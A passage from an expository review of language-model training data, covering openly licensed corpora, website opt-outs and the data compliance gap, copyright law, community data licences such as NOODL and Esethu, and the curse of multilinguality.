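Comma's results aren't enough to determine how much the repetition hurt its performance. Its average score rose by 2.7 points between the two runs, and Llama's rose by 2.4 points from version 1 to version 2, so the repetition doesn't seem to have done serious harm. But Meta changed more than the length of training between the two Llamas, and Comma's score on the harder ARC questions fell from 52.8% to 45.8%. A clean comparison would require a third Comma model trained on 2 trillion tokens with much less repetition, and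 the Common Pile doesn't contain enough text for that.

The shortage is much more serious at the scale at which companies now train. Kandpal and colleagues included Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as an example of current practice in 2025. It is about the same size as Comma but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. It scored 77.0% on MMLU and 94.5% on HumanEval, while the longer-trained version of Comma scored 49.8% and 44.2%. Training on that many tokens from the cleaned Common Pile would take about 78 passes through the whole dataset, including the patents.

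### Why open text leaves so much out

Kandpal and colleagues reject the idea that unlicensed text is what makes models good. They attribute FineWeb's lead to its much larger pool of raw text, which let its makers be pickier about what they kept. This is probably part of the explanation, but OSCAR's makers weren't picky at all, and the model trained on their corpus still beat the Common Pile's on all three tests of everyday common sense. It seems more likely that the Common Pile lacks certain kinds of text. It has little text about subjects such as hobbies and sports, and little in forms such as personal blogs and tutorials. Kandpal and colleagues cite research which found that HellaSwag scores depend most on these kinds of text.

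Copyright covers almost anything original that someone writes down, so people can't freely reuse text unless a law or licence allows it. US law puts a federal employee's report in the public domain. Research funders require open access, programmers expect one another to choose a licence, and the copyright on books eventually expires. Someone who blogs about their vegetable garden has usually never thought about licences, so others can't freely reuse their writing even if the blogger would be happy to let them. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange are large exceptions, because their contributors write under an open licence.

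Openness and inclusiveness conflict directly here. A developer who accepts only open text gets a lot from officials, judges, scientists, programmers and long-dead writers, and very little from anyone else. The restriction affects the style of the text as well as its subjects. *Under the Influence* (2026), which used Common Corpus because its text is legal to share, found that sentences in its sample averaged 38.7 tokens, compared with 24.3 in Wikipedia, which is already formal. The scholarship is also uneven across fields. The Common Pile's main collection of research papers has about 2.4 million in medicine and 27,500 in philosophy.

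The conflict is sharper for smaller languages. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which describes a Yiddish model, reports that historical and edited collections contain little everyday language. The model's developers found only two substantial public sources of informal present-day Yiddish, both online forums. To include everyday language, they went beyond openly licensed text and used the forum posts after removing account details.

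Developers who want a model of the past can train it on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, most of it marked as public domain, and models trained only on that corpus. But a developer who wants a model of present-day Polish can't wait for today's text to come out of copyright.

### Common Corpus and the Dutch experiment

Common Corpus is the most ambitious attempt to build a multilingual corpus of reusable text, with about 2 trillion tokens in some 50 collections. Its licence records are less thorough than the Common Pile's and are incomplete for some documents. It also includes text from OpenAlex, which Kandpal and colleagues rejected as unreliable.

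Even so, Common Corpus contains very little text in some languages. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) count about 8 billion Dutch tokens in it, 0.4% of the total, and say most of this text is around 140 years old. They were collecting data for GPT-NL, a Dutch model that two public research bodies and the country's computing cooperative for universities began at the end of 2023.

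The team's own public corpus has 36 billion Dutch tokens. Municipal council papers supply 14.1 billion of them. Together with official announcements, other government documents, court rulings and parliamentary papers, they bring the state's share to about 63% of the Dutch text. The web contributes almost nothing. The team built a tool that looks for Creative Commons licences in the structure of a web page and records where each one appears. It found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens. The team then removed text under licences it couldn't accept and checked the largest sites by hand, which left 37 million words.

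Van Oort and colleagues also excluded Wikipedia, which the Common Pile includes, and all other text with a share-alike licence. They did so because a model might count as an adaptation of its training text, a question no court has settled. If it does, anyone who trains on share-alike text might have to release the model under the same licence, which a company that wants to sell the model may not accept.

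To replace Wikipedia, the team started from Wikidata, a free database of facts in the form "Willem-Alexander – noble title – Prince of Orange". A program turned these facts into stiff Dutch sentences, and a language model rewrote them. The team considers the results worse than human writing. For speech, they machine-translated English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into Dutch. These translations contain 6.2 billion tokens, about a sixth of the Dutch in the corpus.

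Those transcripts came from YouTube Commons, and 48 billion of the corpus's English tokens came from OpenAlex. The Common Pile had rejected both sources because of licence laundering. The Dutch team was stricter about which licences it accepted, but the Common Pile was stricter about whether a stated licence could be trusted. A corpus that met both standards would be smaller than either existing one.

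GPT-NL itself wasn't trained only on reusable text. Van Oort and colleagues say that its training data includes about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners, under agreements that don't allow the text to be published. That is about 40% of its Dutch text. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reported that the publishers' archives cover more than 30 newspapers and other titles, and that the project expected them to double its supply of high-quality Dutch. In its slides, the project promises the publishers a share of the income in return (GPT-NL, 2026). The Dutch team, like the makers of Soofi S, found that public text didn't give them enough recent writing about the world, and paid for the rest.

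### Relaxing the rules

Another option is to accept more kinds of text as safe. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *MixtureVitae* and call it "permissive-first". They start with openly licensed text and add material they consider low-risk, such as government websites with no explicit licence. They also add large amounts of model-written exercises in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The resulting dataset has 211 billion tokens, less than half as many as the cleaned Common Pile.

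Nezhurina and colleagues, some of whom also built MixtureVitae, ranked it eighth of nine corpora for the smallest models they tested but fourth for the largest. The largest models averaged 56% with MixtureVitae, just behind 57% with FineWeb-Edu. The gap was that small mainly because MixtureVitae did better on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two tests that favour models trained on questions and answers. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu averaged 64% and MixtureVitae 59%. On HellaSwag, MixtureVitae scored 55%, hardly better than the Common Pile's 53%, while FineWeb-Edu scored 67%. Model-written exercises apparently make up for a shortage of exam-style text but not for a lack of blogs and writing about hobbies.

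It is also debatable whether MixtureVitae answers the original question. Nguyen and colleagues accept text from a model if the model has a permissive licence and worked from permissively licensed material. But a company can put a permissive licence on a model that it trained on copyrighted books, and the exercises that model writes may reproduce some of what it learned from them. The Common Pile excludes model-written text for this kind of reason. For anyone who shares that worry, MixtureVitae's score is evidence about clever data design but does not prove that open text is enough.

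A third group has found a use for openly licensed models that doesn't require them to be very good. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, trained a model called TinyComma, with 1.8 billion parameters, on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. They then paired it with Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model that can recite parts of famous novels. For every next token, they multiply the two models' probabilities in the form

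*p* ∝ *p*ₛ^*w* × *p*ₗ^(1−*w*)

where *p*ₛ comes from the small model, *p*ₗ from the large one, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight rises when the two disagree too strongly, since a large disagreement often means that the large model is reciting.

Suppose there are only two possible next words. The large model gives the novel's actual next word a probability of 0.99, and the small model gives it 0.01. With *w* at one half, each word gets a probability of 0.5, and the recitation soon breaks off. He and colleagues report that across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the excess copying and kept the text nearly as fluent and accurate as before. The method reduces the legal risk of using a model trained on unlicensed text, but it still relies mainly on such a model.

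### How far from the frontier?

Models trained only on reusable text are far behind the best models. When Comma came out in 2025, it was roughly level with models from 2023. Qwen3 8B, which easily beat it, was a small model even then. TinyComma and the Polish models of 2026 are small or serve special purposes. Larger projects that advertise their respect for copyright generally follow a weaker rule than open licensing. The makers of the Swiss model Apertus, for example, leave out text whose owners have opted out and use much of the rest.

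GPT-NL is larger, with 26 billion parameters, and benefits from having licensed newspapers in its training data. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that it summarises better than older models such as GPT-3, a modest claim given that GPT-3 dates from 2020. GPT-NL's makers want it to summarise, simplify and answer questions about documents that the user supplies, and never meant it to be a store of knowledge. A corpus full of council minutes may therefore do less harm than it would in a general assistant. KB, the Dutch national library, is one of four organisations testing a beta version released in February 2026, and expects the public release at the end of the year.

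The supply of open text is growing. Kandpal and colleagues found that about half of the Common Pile's text with reliable dates is from 2020 or later, which implies that the total doubles roughly every five years. At that pace, the cleaned corpus would take about 30 years to reach the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3, though some of those tokens were surely repeats or model-written text.

Libraries could help the supply of reusable text grow faster. The Common Pile contains almost 300,000 public domain books scanned by the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive. Many were converted to text with outdated software that misread the pages. Kandpal and colleagues expect that current software would greatly improve the text, and they hope to persuade more libraries, museums and archives to publish their holdings. Those holdings would add many more old books, but not the blogs and everyday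 conversation that the Common Pile lacks most.

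## May text be used when its owners or its community object?

Most people who publish on the web never put an open licence on their text, and a growing number explicitly refuse to let AI companies train on it. Developers therefore have to decide how to treat text whose owners have said nothing about its use, as well as text whose owners have objected. The Common Pile excludes both, and so leaves out most of the web. Other developers exclude only the text whose owners have objected.

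Whether the second policy is a fair compromise depends on who counts as an owner and whether owners can make their objections known.

### How the owner of a website can refuse

The standard method is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website that lists crawlers and the pages each should avoid. For example, a site owner can use the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` to ask the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI to stay away from the entire site. The convention dates from 1995, when site owners mostly wanted to keep crawlers from overloading their servers or following endless calendar pages. According to *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, all major search engines follow it, although the file has no legal force of its own.

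Owners can also refuse in their terms of service, the legal agreement between a website and its visitors. Because terms are written in ordinary language, owners can use them to make distinctions that robots.txt can't express, such as allowing search engines and academic research but forbidding commercial AI. Most crawlers collect pages regardless of the terms, so an owner can't keep them out with terms alone. But an owner who uses only robots.txt may have no legal remedy.

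Robots.txt is an awkward way to refuse AI training because an owner has to list AI crawlers by name. A new company's crawler can take everything until the owner learns of it and adds it to the list. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", two names that Anthropic says it doesn't use, but not ClaudeBot, its real crawler. The owners of those sites presumably meant to keep Anthropic out.

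The person who controls a site's robots.txt file isn't always the person who wrote the text. Someone who posts recipes on a forum can't edit that file, but the forum's owner could use it to block AI crawlers and sell the same posts to an AI company.

### How much of the web has opted out?

*Consent in Crisis* (2024) audited the websites behind three large corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Longpre and colleagues took the roughly 3,950 sites that supplied the most text, plus 10,000 others chosen at random. They collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, covering January 2016 to April 2024, to see when owners changed what they allowed.

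By April 2024, sites that supplied about 5% of C4's tokens had used robots.txt to block at least one major AI organisation's crawler entirely. Among C4's largest sources, the figure was 28%, up from less than 3% a year earlier. Terms of service restricted about 45% of the corpus.

The 28% includes every site that fully blocks at least one of the organisations in the study, so no single developer lost that much. Sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. About half of the text that was closed to OpenAI's crawler could therefore still enter Common Crawl's public archive, which OpenAI can download.

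The 45% is a rougher estimate, extrapolated from a sample, with a margin of error from about 28% to 58%. Most of the clauses behind it forbid crawling of any kind, and clauses that specifically mention generative AI began to spread only in 2024. The figure therefore doesn't show that the owners of nearly half the web object to AI training, though an owner who forbids all crawling has hardly agreed to it.

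A site's terms of service and its robots.txt file often conflict. Sites that supplied 35% of the tokens from C4's largest sources forbade crawling in their terms but did not restrict it in robots.txt. A developer who checks only robots.txt would take all of that text in good faith.

News sites, forums and social media account for most of the new restrictions. By April 2024, owners had fully restricted nearly 45% of the news text from the largest sources, up from 3% a year earlier. A developer who complies will have relatively more text from company websites and online shops, and less text that is recent. Respecting these restrictions therefore makes a corpus less inclusive of some kinds of content.

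Some refusals also shut out people the owners did not object to. Naming every AI crawler is tedious, so some owners ban all crawlers. Others block Common Crawl or the Internet Archive to stop AI companies from using the copies these organizations keep. But researchers use those copies too, and more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl. Longpre and colleagues would like a new standard that lets owners specify which uses they allow, rather than which crawlers, so that a site could allow search but not training.

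Later counts are somewhat higher. Longpre and colleagues forecast that owners would close another 2 to 4% of the three corpora's tokens by April 2025. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found that owners had closed about 8% of the tokens in a different corpus, FineWeb-Edu, to AI crawlers as of January 2025. The paper's project website lists more than 487,000 English-language domains and 333,000 multilingual ones that restrict AI crawlers, but these counts of sites can't be compared directly with shares of text.

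### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues, who work at two Swiss universities, wanted to know how much a model loses when its developer respects these refusals. They call the loss the data compliance gap. To measure it, a developer trains two models that differ only in their corpora. One gets all the text and the other gets what remains after removing every site that has opted out. Then

gap = score with all text − score with compliant text

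so a positive gap means that compliance hurt the model. The gap isn't a fixed property of the web. It depends on the test, the size of the model and the length of training.

At 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the model trained on all the text averaged 42.5% over ten standard tests and the compliant model averaged 42.8%, so the gap was effectively zero. The two models were within 1.5 points of each other on every test except Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. There the compliant model scored 57.5% and the other 52.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Without Winogrande, the model trained on all the text would have been ahead by only 0.3 points.

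Both models were so small, however, that they scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, no better than guessing, and 32% on MMLU, only a little better. If a model has barely learned a subject, its score can't show much about what it lost by missing some of the sources. A separate test of factual knowledge did find that the compliant model was worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at resisting false statements that people had designed to fool language models.

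Medicine was the clearest loss. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a compliant model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more. In some runs they put back documents from major sites that had opted out:

| Sites put back | Biomedical research questions | Public health and science claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| News | 61.2% | 44.7% |
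| Mathematics and science | 61.6% | 45.6% |
| Medical | 63.0% | 46.9% |

Gains of about two points are modest but larger than the differences among the other three runs. In a much shorter version of the experiment, the medical sites made almost no difference. Perhaps specialised text helps only once a model is fairly competent, in which case the gap would be larger for the models people use. Nobody seems to have run the comparison at that scale.

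When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus, it lost another 4% of its tokens, but the model's average score barely changed, to 42.6%. The model did no worse even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, probably because other sites report the same facts or copy the articles. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a long identical passage with a New York Times article. After the filter removed the newspaper's own site, 0.267% still did, and many of those were republished articles.

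The filter removed only about a quarter of these overlaps. A robots.txt opt-out covers a website, but the text can still circulate elsewhere. The compliant model did reproduce slightly less of the newspaper's wording than the other model, and it retained slightly less of the information in the articles.

The near-zero gap doesn't show that publishers' articles are worthless to an AI company. Suppose three newspapers report a flood, and a model can answer questions about the flood if its corpus contains at least one of the reports. Removing any one report makes no difference, but removing all three leaves the model unable to answer them. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages each contributor's effect over every possible combination of the others, so it gives each newspaper a third of the credit. Fan and colleagues used the simpler comparison because computing Shapley values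 would mean training a model on every combination of sources.

The data compliance gap measures only the effect of some owners withdrawing their text while others keep theirs available. It could stay near zero for years and then rise quickly as the substitute text is withdrawn too.

### Applying new refusals to old copies

A robots.txt file applies when a crawler visits a site and has no effect on copies that already exist. Common Crawl follows the file, but if a newspaper blocks its crawler in 2024, the articles Common Crawl saved in 2015 remain in the archive, and anyone can still train on them.

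The makers of Apertus, a family of Swiss models with up to 70 billion parameters, decided to apply refusals retroactively. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how they did it:

1. Rank web domains by how much text they supply to two large corpora, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages, and take the top million from each list.
2. Download each domain's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025.
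3. If the file blocks AI crawlers, delete the blocked text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.
4. If there is no file, or the site has gone offline, keep the text.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. Owners of non-English sites may object less often to AI training, or they may have heard less about AI crawlers. A low rate of opting out is evidence of consent only if people know they can opt out.

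The method didn't check sites outside the top million on each list. Under the fourth step, Apertus also treats a dead website as if its owner had consented. The paper describes the resulting text as permissive content, but owners don't grant a licence by not objecting.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also changed the training objective so that the model skips some tokens when it learns from a passage. This made the model much less likely to recite text, even after training on the same passage 128 times. That should satisfy an owner who fears a model will reproduce their articles, but not one who objects to training altogether.

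Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens with opt-outs applied retroactively, so the practice is feasible at that scale. Nobody has trained a second version of the model with the deleted text included, so it is unknown whether the performance gap is still near zero.

The two default rules reduce model performance by very different amounts. Small models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored about seven points higher than models trained on the Common Pile, whereas removing the opted-out sites from FineWeb-Edu made almost no difference. Most of the performance lost under a strict consent rule therefore comes from excluding people who have said nothing. Ignoring an explicit refusal is hard to defend because, at least for now, a developer gains very little by it. Whether silence amounts to permission matters much more for performance, but Longpre and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the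 earlier absence of restrictions implied consent.

### Where copyright law stands

The law differs from place to place. In the United States the main issue is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in cases about books, though one of them warned that training on copyrighted work would often be illegal. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) covers these cases and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which received final approval in July 2026. The settlement concerned pirated copies of books, so it doesn't establish whether a company may train on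 a book it has bought. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out by expressly reserving that use. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine text for scientific purposes even if the owner has opted out. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

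An objection in robots.txt could decide a case in Europe, while an American judge applying the usual fair use factors would consider matters such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. Neither system gives special weight to objections from a people or a language community.

### When a community objects

Copyright law assigns rights to an author or a publisher. If a researcher records an elder telling a traditional story, the researcher may own the rights to the recording, and the story itself may have no legal owner. The elder's community may still regard both as theirs.

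Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, apply it to research in New Zealand. They define Māori data as data about Māori people and culture, or about environments in which Māori have rights or interests, and they call it a *taonga*, a treasured possession. This claim is much wider than copyright, because it could cover a scientist's measurements of a river and doesn't expire after a set number of years.

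The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, set out four principles in 2019 under the name CARE:

- **Collective benefit:** the people whom the data concerns should gain from its use.
- **Authority to control:** they should decide how others use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should answer to the people it concerns.
- **Ethics:** the rights and wellbeing of those people should guide every stage of the work.

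CARE complements FAIR, an older set of principles under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two can be combined because FAIR doesn't require data to be open. As Brown and colleagues explain, it requires only that the conditions of access be clear. A public catalogue can list a recording while the community decides who may listen to it. Brown and colleagues also say that New Zealand's universities have no internal way to track the Māori data they hold, so neither the universities nor Māori can govern it.

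Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, is an example of community control over language data. It has supported the use of the Māori language for more than 30 years and has built speech and language software, including a pronunciation app. In its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku treats data sovereignty as inseparable from Māori self-determination and from *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Azin, Caudill and colleagues report in *IKTRACE* (2026) that it refused companies' offers to buy its recordings.

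The station releases its software under what it calls Kaitiakitanga licences. According to Kukutai (2024), the licence for the service that powers the pronunciation app forbids surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori corpora. The ban on building corpora, which an open licence couldn't contain, would presumably stop a company from running thousands of hours of broadcasts through the station's speech recognition to produce a training set for a rival product.

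Azin and colleagues also mention the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in North America. Its policies forbid unauthorised data mining, and in one case it demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data.

### Licences with different terms for different users

African researchers have made a similar case in more economic terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that openness in AI helps people learn from one another but can conflict with privacy and proprietary rights, including those of the communities that supply the data. The lawyers Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino created the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) to address this concern.

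Tarkowski (2026) explains in *NOODL* that a multinational company's greater resources let it turn an openly licensed dataset into a product sooner than a researcher in Nairobi could, and that it can add data the researcher doesn't have. By the time a local firm has built something, the company's product may already have taken the market. Omino reports that language communities want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them".

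NOODL keeps the familiar conditions of attribution and share-alike, but sets different terms for users in different countries. Those in Africa and other developing countries, meaning any country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income, can use the data free of charge. Everyone else must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider names, such as money, access to computers, training, or a role in building the system.

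Researchers at the South African company Lelapa AI and several partners created a related licence called Esethu, described in *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025). Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes, but companies need a separate commercial licence. African companies get it free. Others pay, and the contract requires all the money to go towards more data in isiXhosa or another African language.

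Mozilla, which has for years collected recordings from volunteers through its Common Voice project, launched a data-sharing platform called Mozilla Data Collective in November 2025. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) says that communities can use it to sell their datasets and set the conditions. Providers can share openly, choose an existing licence or write their own. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reports that sellers keep their full price and buyers pay the platform an extra 5%.

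| Terms | Research | Commercial use | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons attribution licence | Free for everyone | Free for everyone | Credit |
| NOODL | Free in developing countries; elsewhere in exchange for a benefit | Same as for research | Credit, and the benefit it names |
| Esethu | Free for everyone | Free for African companies; others pay a fee | Credit, and money for new data |
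| Mozilla Data Collective | Provider decides | Provider decides | Its full asking price, if it sets one |

Only the first of these licences meets the Open Definition. NOODL and Esethu fail because they distinguish between users, which is their purpose.

The boundaries are hard to draw. NOODL's creators wanted to restrain powerful AI companies, but the World Bank doesn't class China as a high-income country, so Chinese companies are exempt from the extra obligations. Lelapa AI's researchers drew the boundary around Africa instead, because they also see imbalances of power among developing countries. They then had to define an African company, and settled on one registered and headquartered in Africa, or one abroad whose largest shareholding is African.

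Descriptions of NOODL's commercial terms also differ. Tarkowski says the licence contains no general restriction on commercial use. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, describes limits on where users in developing countries may sell and share. A small developer without a lawyer might well choose a dataset with simpler terms instead.

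Enforcement is a bigger problem. A licence grants permission that the user would otherwise lack. If training on lawfully obtained material turns out to be fair use, a company may not need that permission, and the licence's conditions might not bind it. A contract is stronger because it binds whoever agreed to it. This is why it matters that the Mozilla Foundation began in October 2025 to require developers to create an account and accept terms of service before downloading Common Voice. But even a contract can't bind a stranger who finds a leaked copy.

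### Does control protect a language or isolate it?

Critics of fully open data compare selling a community's own language back to it with extracting raw materials. Te Hiku Media warns in its licence that by simply open sourcing their data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, adds that communities often supply skilled labour as well, labelling data and checking a model's output, for little pay and with no say over the resulting model.

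The economic part of this argument is plausible but short of evidence. Tarkowski clearly explains how a large company could use open data to crowd out local developers, but doesn't document a market where this has happened. Openness can also benefit the weaker party. Rajab and colleagues tested their isiXhosa speech recordings by using them to further train a speech recognition model that Meta had made available for others to build on. This cut the model's errors from 35.6% of words to 31.0%. The recordings, ten hours of speech from eight people, would have been of little use without that model.

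The part of the argument about authority doesn't depend on markets. Someone can refuse to sell a family photograph without proving that the buyer would have profited from it.

Supporters of open data reply that restrictions deprive speakers of technology. According to Marivate, Africa has 2,144 languages, but as few as 150 may have any speech recognition system, and regional language models serve only 20. For isiXhosa, which has about 8 million native speakers, Rajab and colleagues counted only about 61 hours of publicly available speech. The choice of terms matters more for such a language than for English, because each dataset is a larger share of the total. Negotiation also takes time and trust, as Marivate acknowledges. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, which would hardly have been possible if each language had required its own agreement.

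This reply is strongest against a community that would otherwise have released its data openly, but often the community would otherwise have released nothing. Rajab and colleagues describe an earlier project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of the Namibian language Oshiwambo, with English translations. Its creators never released them because they could not find a licence designed for African data that would benefit the people who had made the data. A restrictive licence might have made those sentences available to researchers.

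Whether restricted data can pay for itself is much less certain. Rajab and colleagues project that fees could expand their dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of creating the original dataset and grows by 20% each quarter. If an hour of speech always costs the same, 1% of the original cost buys 0.1 hours, and four quarters of revenue buy 3 × (0.1 + 0.12 + 0.144 + 0.173), or about 1.6 hours. The projection must therefore depend on further, unstated assumptions, and it describes planned rather than actual sales. There is even less evidence about NOODL. In April 2026, Tarkowski knew of only one dataset that used it, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers.

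Communities also disagree about this. More than half a million people have contributed to Common Voice, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that as generative AI spread, some of the communities involved still favoured fully open licences while others wanted more transparency, control or payment. Similar disagreements must exist within each community. A Dholuo speaker who wants a voice assistant for her grandmother may care very little who owns the company behind it. The people who recorded the Dholuo speech chose NOODL together in workshops. Workshops are a good way to find out what contributors want, but they can't establish what the language's 5 million speakers want.

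There is still a good reason to let communities decide. When a language community restricts its recordings, its own speakers bear most of the loss, because few other people need a model that understands them. They therefore have more reason than anyone else to weigh that loss properly, whereas a newspaper that opts out leaves most of the loss to the model's users. Funders that require every dataset they pay for to be fully open, as Okorie says many in Africa do, take the decision away from these speakers.

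Owners and communities can realistically control only material that isn't online yet. The text for the 1,811 languages in Apertus came from FineWeb-2, a corpus that anyone can download, and a new licence won't remove the copies people already have. But Marivate notes that large amounts of material in African languages are still in physical archives or inaccessible digital formats. The communities concerned can still set the terms for those collections before anyone publishes them.

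## Does adding more languages make a model worse?

Even when a community is happy to share its text, a developer may hesitate to use it because adding a language could make the model worse at those it already handles. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality, a name Alexis Conneau and colleagues introduced in 2020. If the effect is severe, Apertus handles its 1,811 languages less well than it would have handled a smaller set.

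A model has a fixed number of parameters, and every language brings its own words, spelling and grammar. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) explains that a model shares many of its parameters across languages but needs some for each language alone, so adding enough languages will use up its capacity. Small models reach this limit with fewer languages.

Training on one language can also improve a model's performance in another, which researchers call transfer. A model trained on a lot of Spanish has less to learn about Portuguese, because many of the words and most of the grammar are similar. Facts learned in one language can transfer to another too. Adding languages therefore tends to help at first and hurt later, and the practical question is how many can be added before the model gets worse.

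Adding even a few languages can make a small model worse. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tests a compact model that rewrites informal spelling in standard form. Most languages did best when the model learned between one and four languages, and more data didn't make up for the harm from adding others. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that read text as images, even though each language kept the same amount of data and computing. But a larger version trained on all the languages did better on every test than the smaller models trained on fewer languages.

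The curse of multilinguality may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the internal space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more extra room than going from 10 to 100. It also finds that real models still get worse as languages are added, so training evidently doesn't use the space nearly as efficiently as the proof allows.

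### How much of each language to use

After choosing the languages, a developer must still decide how much of each to include. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, and wants to train on 100 billion. Proportional sampling gives Swahili 0.1% of the run, or 100 million tokens, so the model never sees nine tenths of the Swahili text. The usual remedy is temperature sampling, which raises the size of each language to a power below 1 before working out the shares:

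share of a language = (its size)^(1/τ) ÷ (sum of all the sizes, each raised to 1/τ)

When the temperature τ is 3.3, the power is about 0.3. Since 1,000^0.3 is about 7.9 and 1^0.3 is 1, Swahili's share becomes 1 ÷ 8.9, or about 11%. That is 11 billion tokens from a supply of 1 billion, so the model trains on the same Swahili text about 11 times.

| Power | Swahili's share | Swahili tokens in the run | Passes through the Swahili text |
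|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 0.1% | 0.1 billion | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 3.1 billion | 3 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 11.2 billion | 11 |
| 0 (equal shares) | 50% | 50 billion | 50 |

These sizes are realistic. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used a web corpus with 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili. Repeating the data brought the usual diminishing returns in the paper's Hindi and Swahili models, and its formula for repetition implies that the gains have a limit, no matter how many extra passes are made.

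### Four hundred languages alongside English

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the curse of multilinguality at a larger scale than most earlier work. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. English always supplied 40 billion tokens, and the other 60 billion came from the largest other languages in FineWeb-2. The number of these languages varied between models, from 25 to 50 and so on up to 400. They trained each version twice, once with proportional sampling and once with a temperature of 3.3. The table gives the average penalty on unseen English text, where lower is better, and the average score on English tests, which has a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

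| Other languages | Penalty, proportional | Penalty, temperature 3.3 | Score, proportional | Score, temperature 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Adding 375 languages did English no measurable harm under proportional sampling. Under temperature sampling, its penalty rose by 0.032, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 3% less probability. The average penalty for the other languages stayed stable under proportional sampling and rose by up to about 0.1 under temperature sampling. Part of that rise occurred because the added languages replaced some of the text in the established languages. The rise was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues enlarged the runs so that the established languages kept the same number of tokens.

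The proportional result is less impressive than it sounds because, by the paper's token counts, the 300 smallest of the 400 languages shared only about 100 million tokens, a thousandth of the run. So little text was unlikely to do any damage, and the model can't have learned much of those languages from it either. Temperature sampling is a better test of the curse because it gave the same 300 languages more than 16 billion tokens, and the harm to English was still small.

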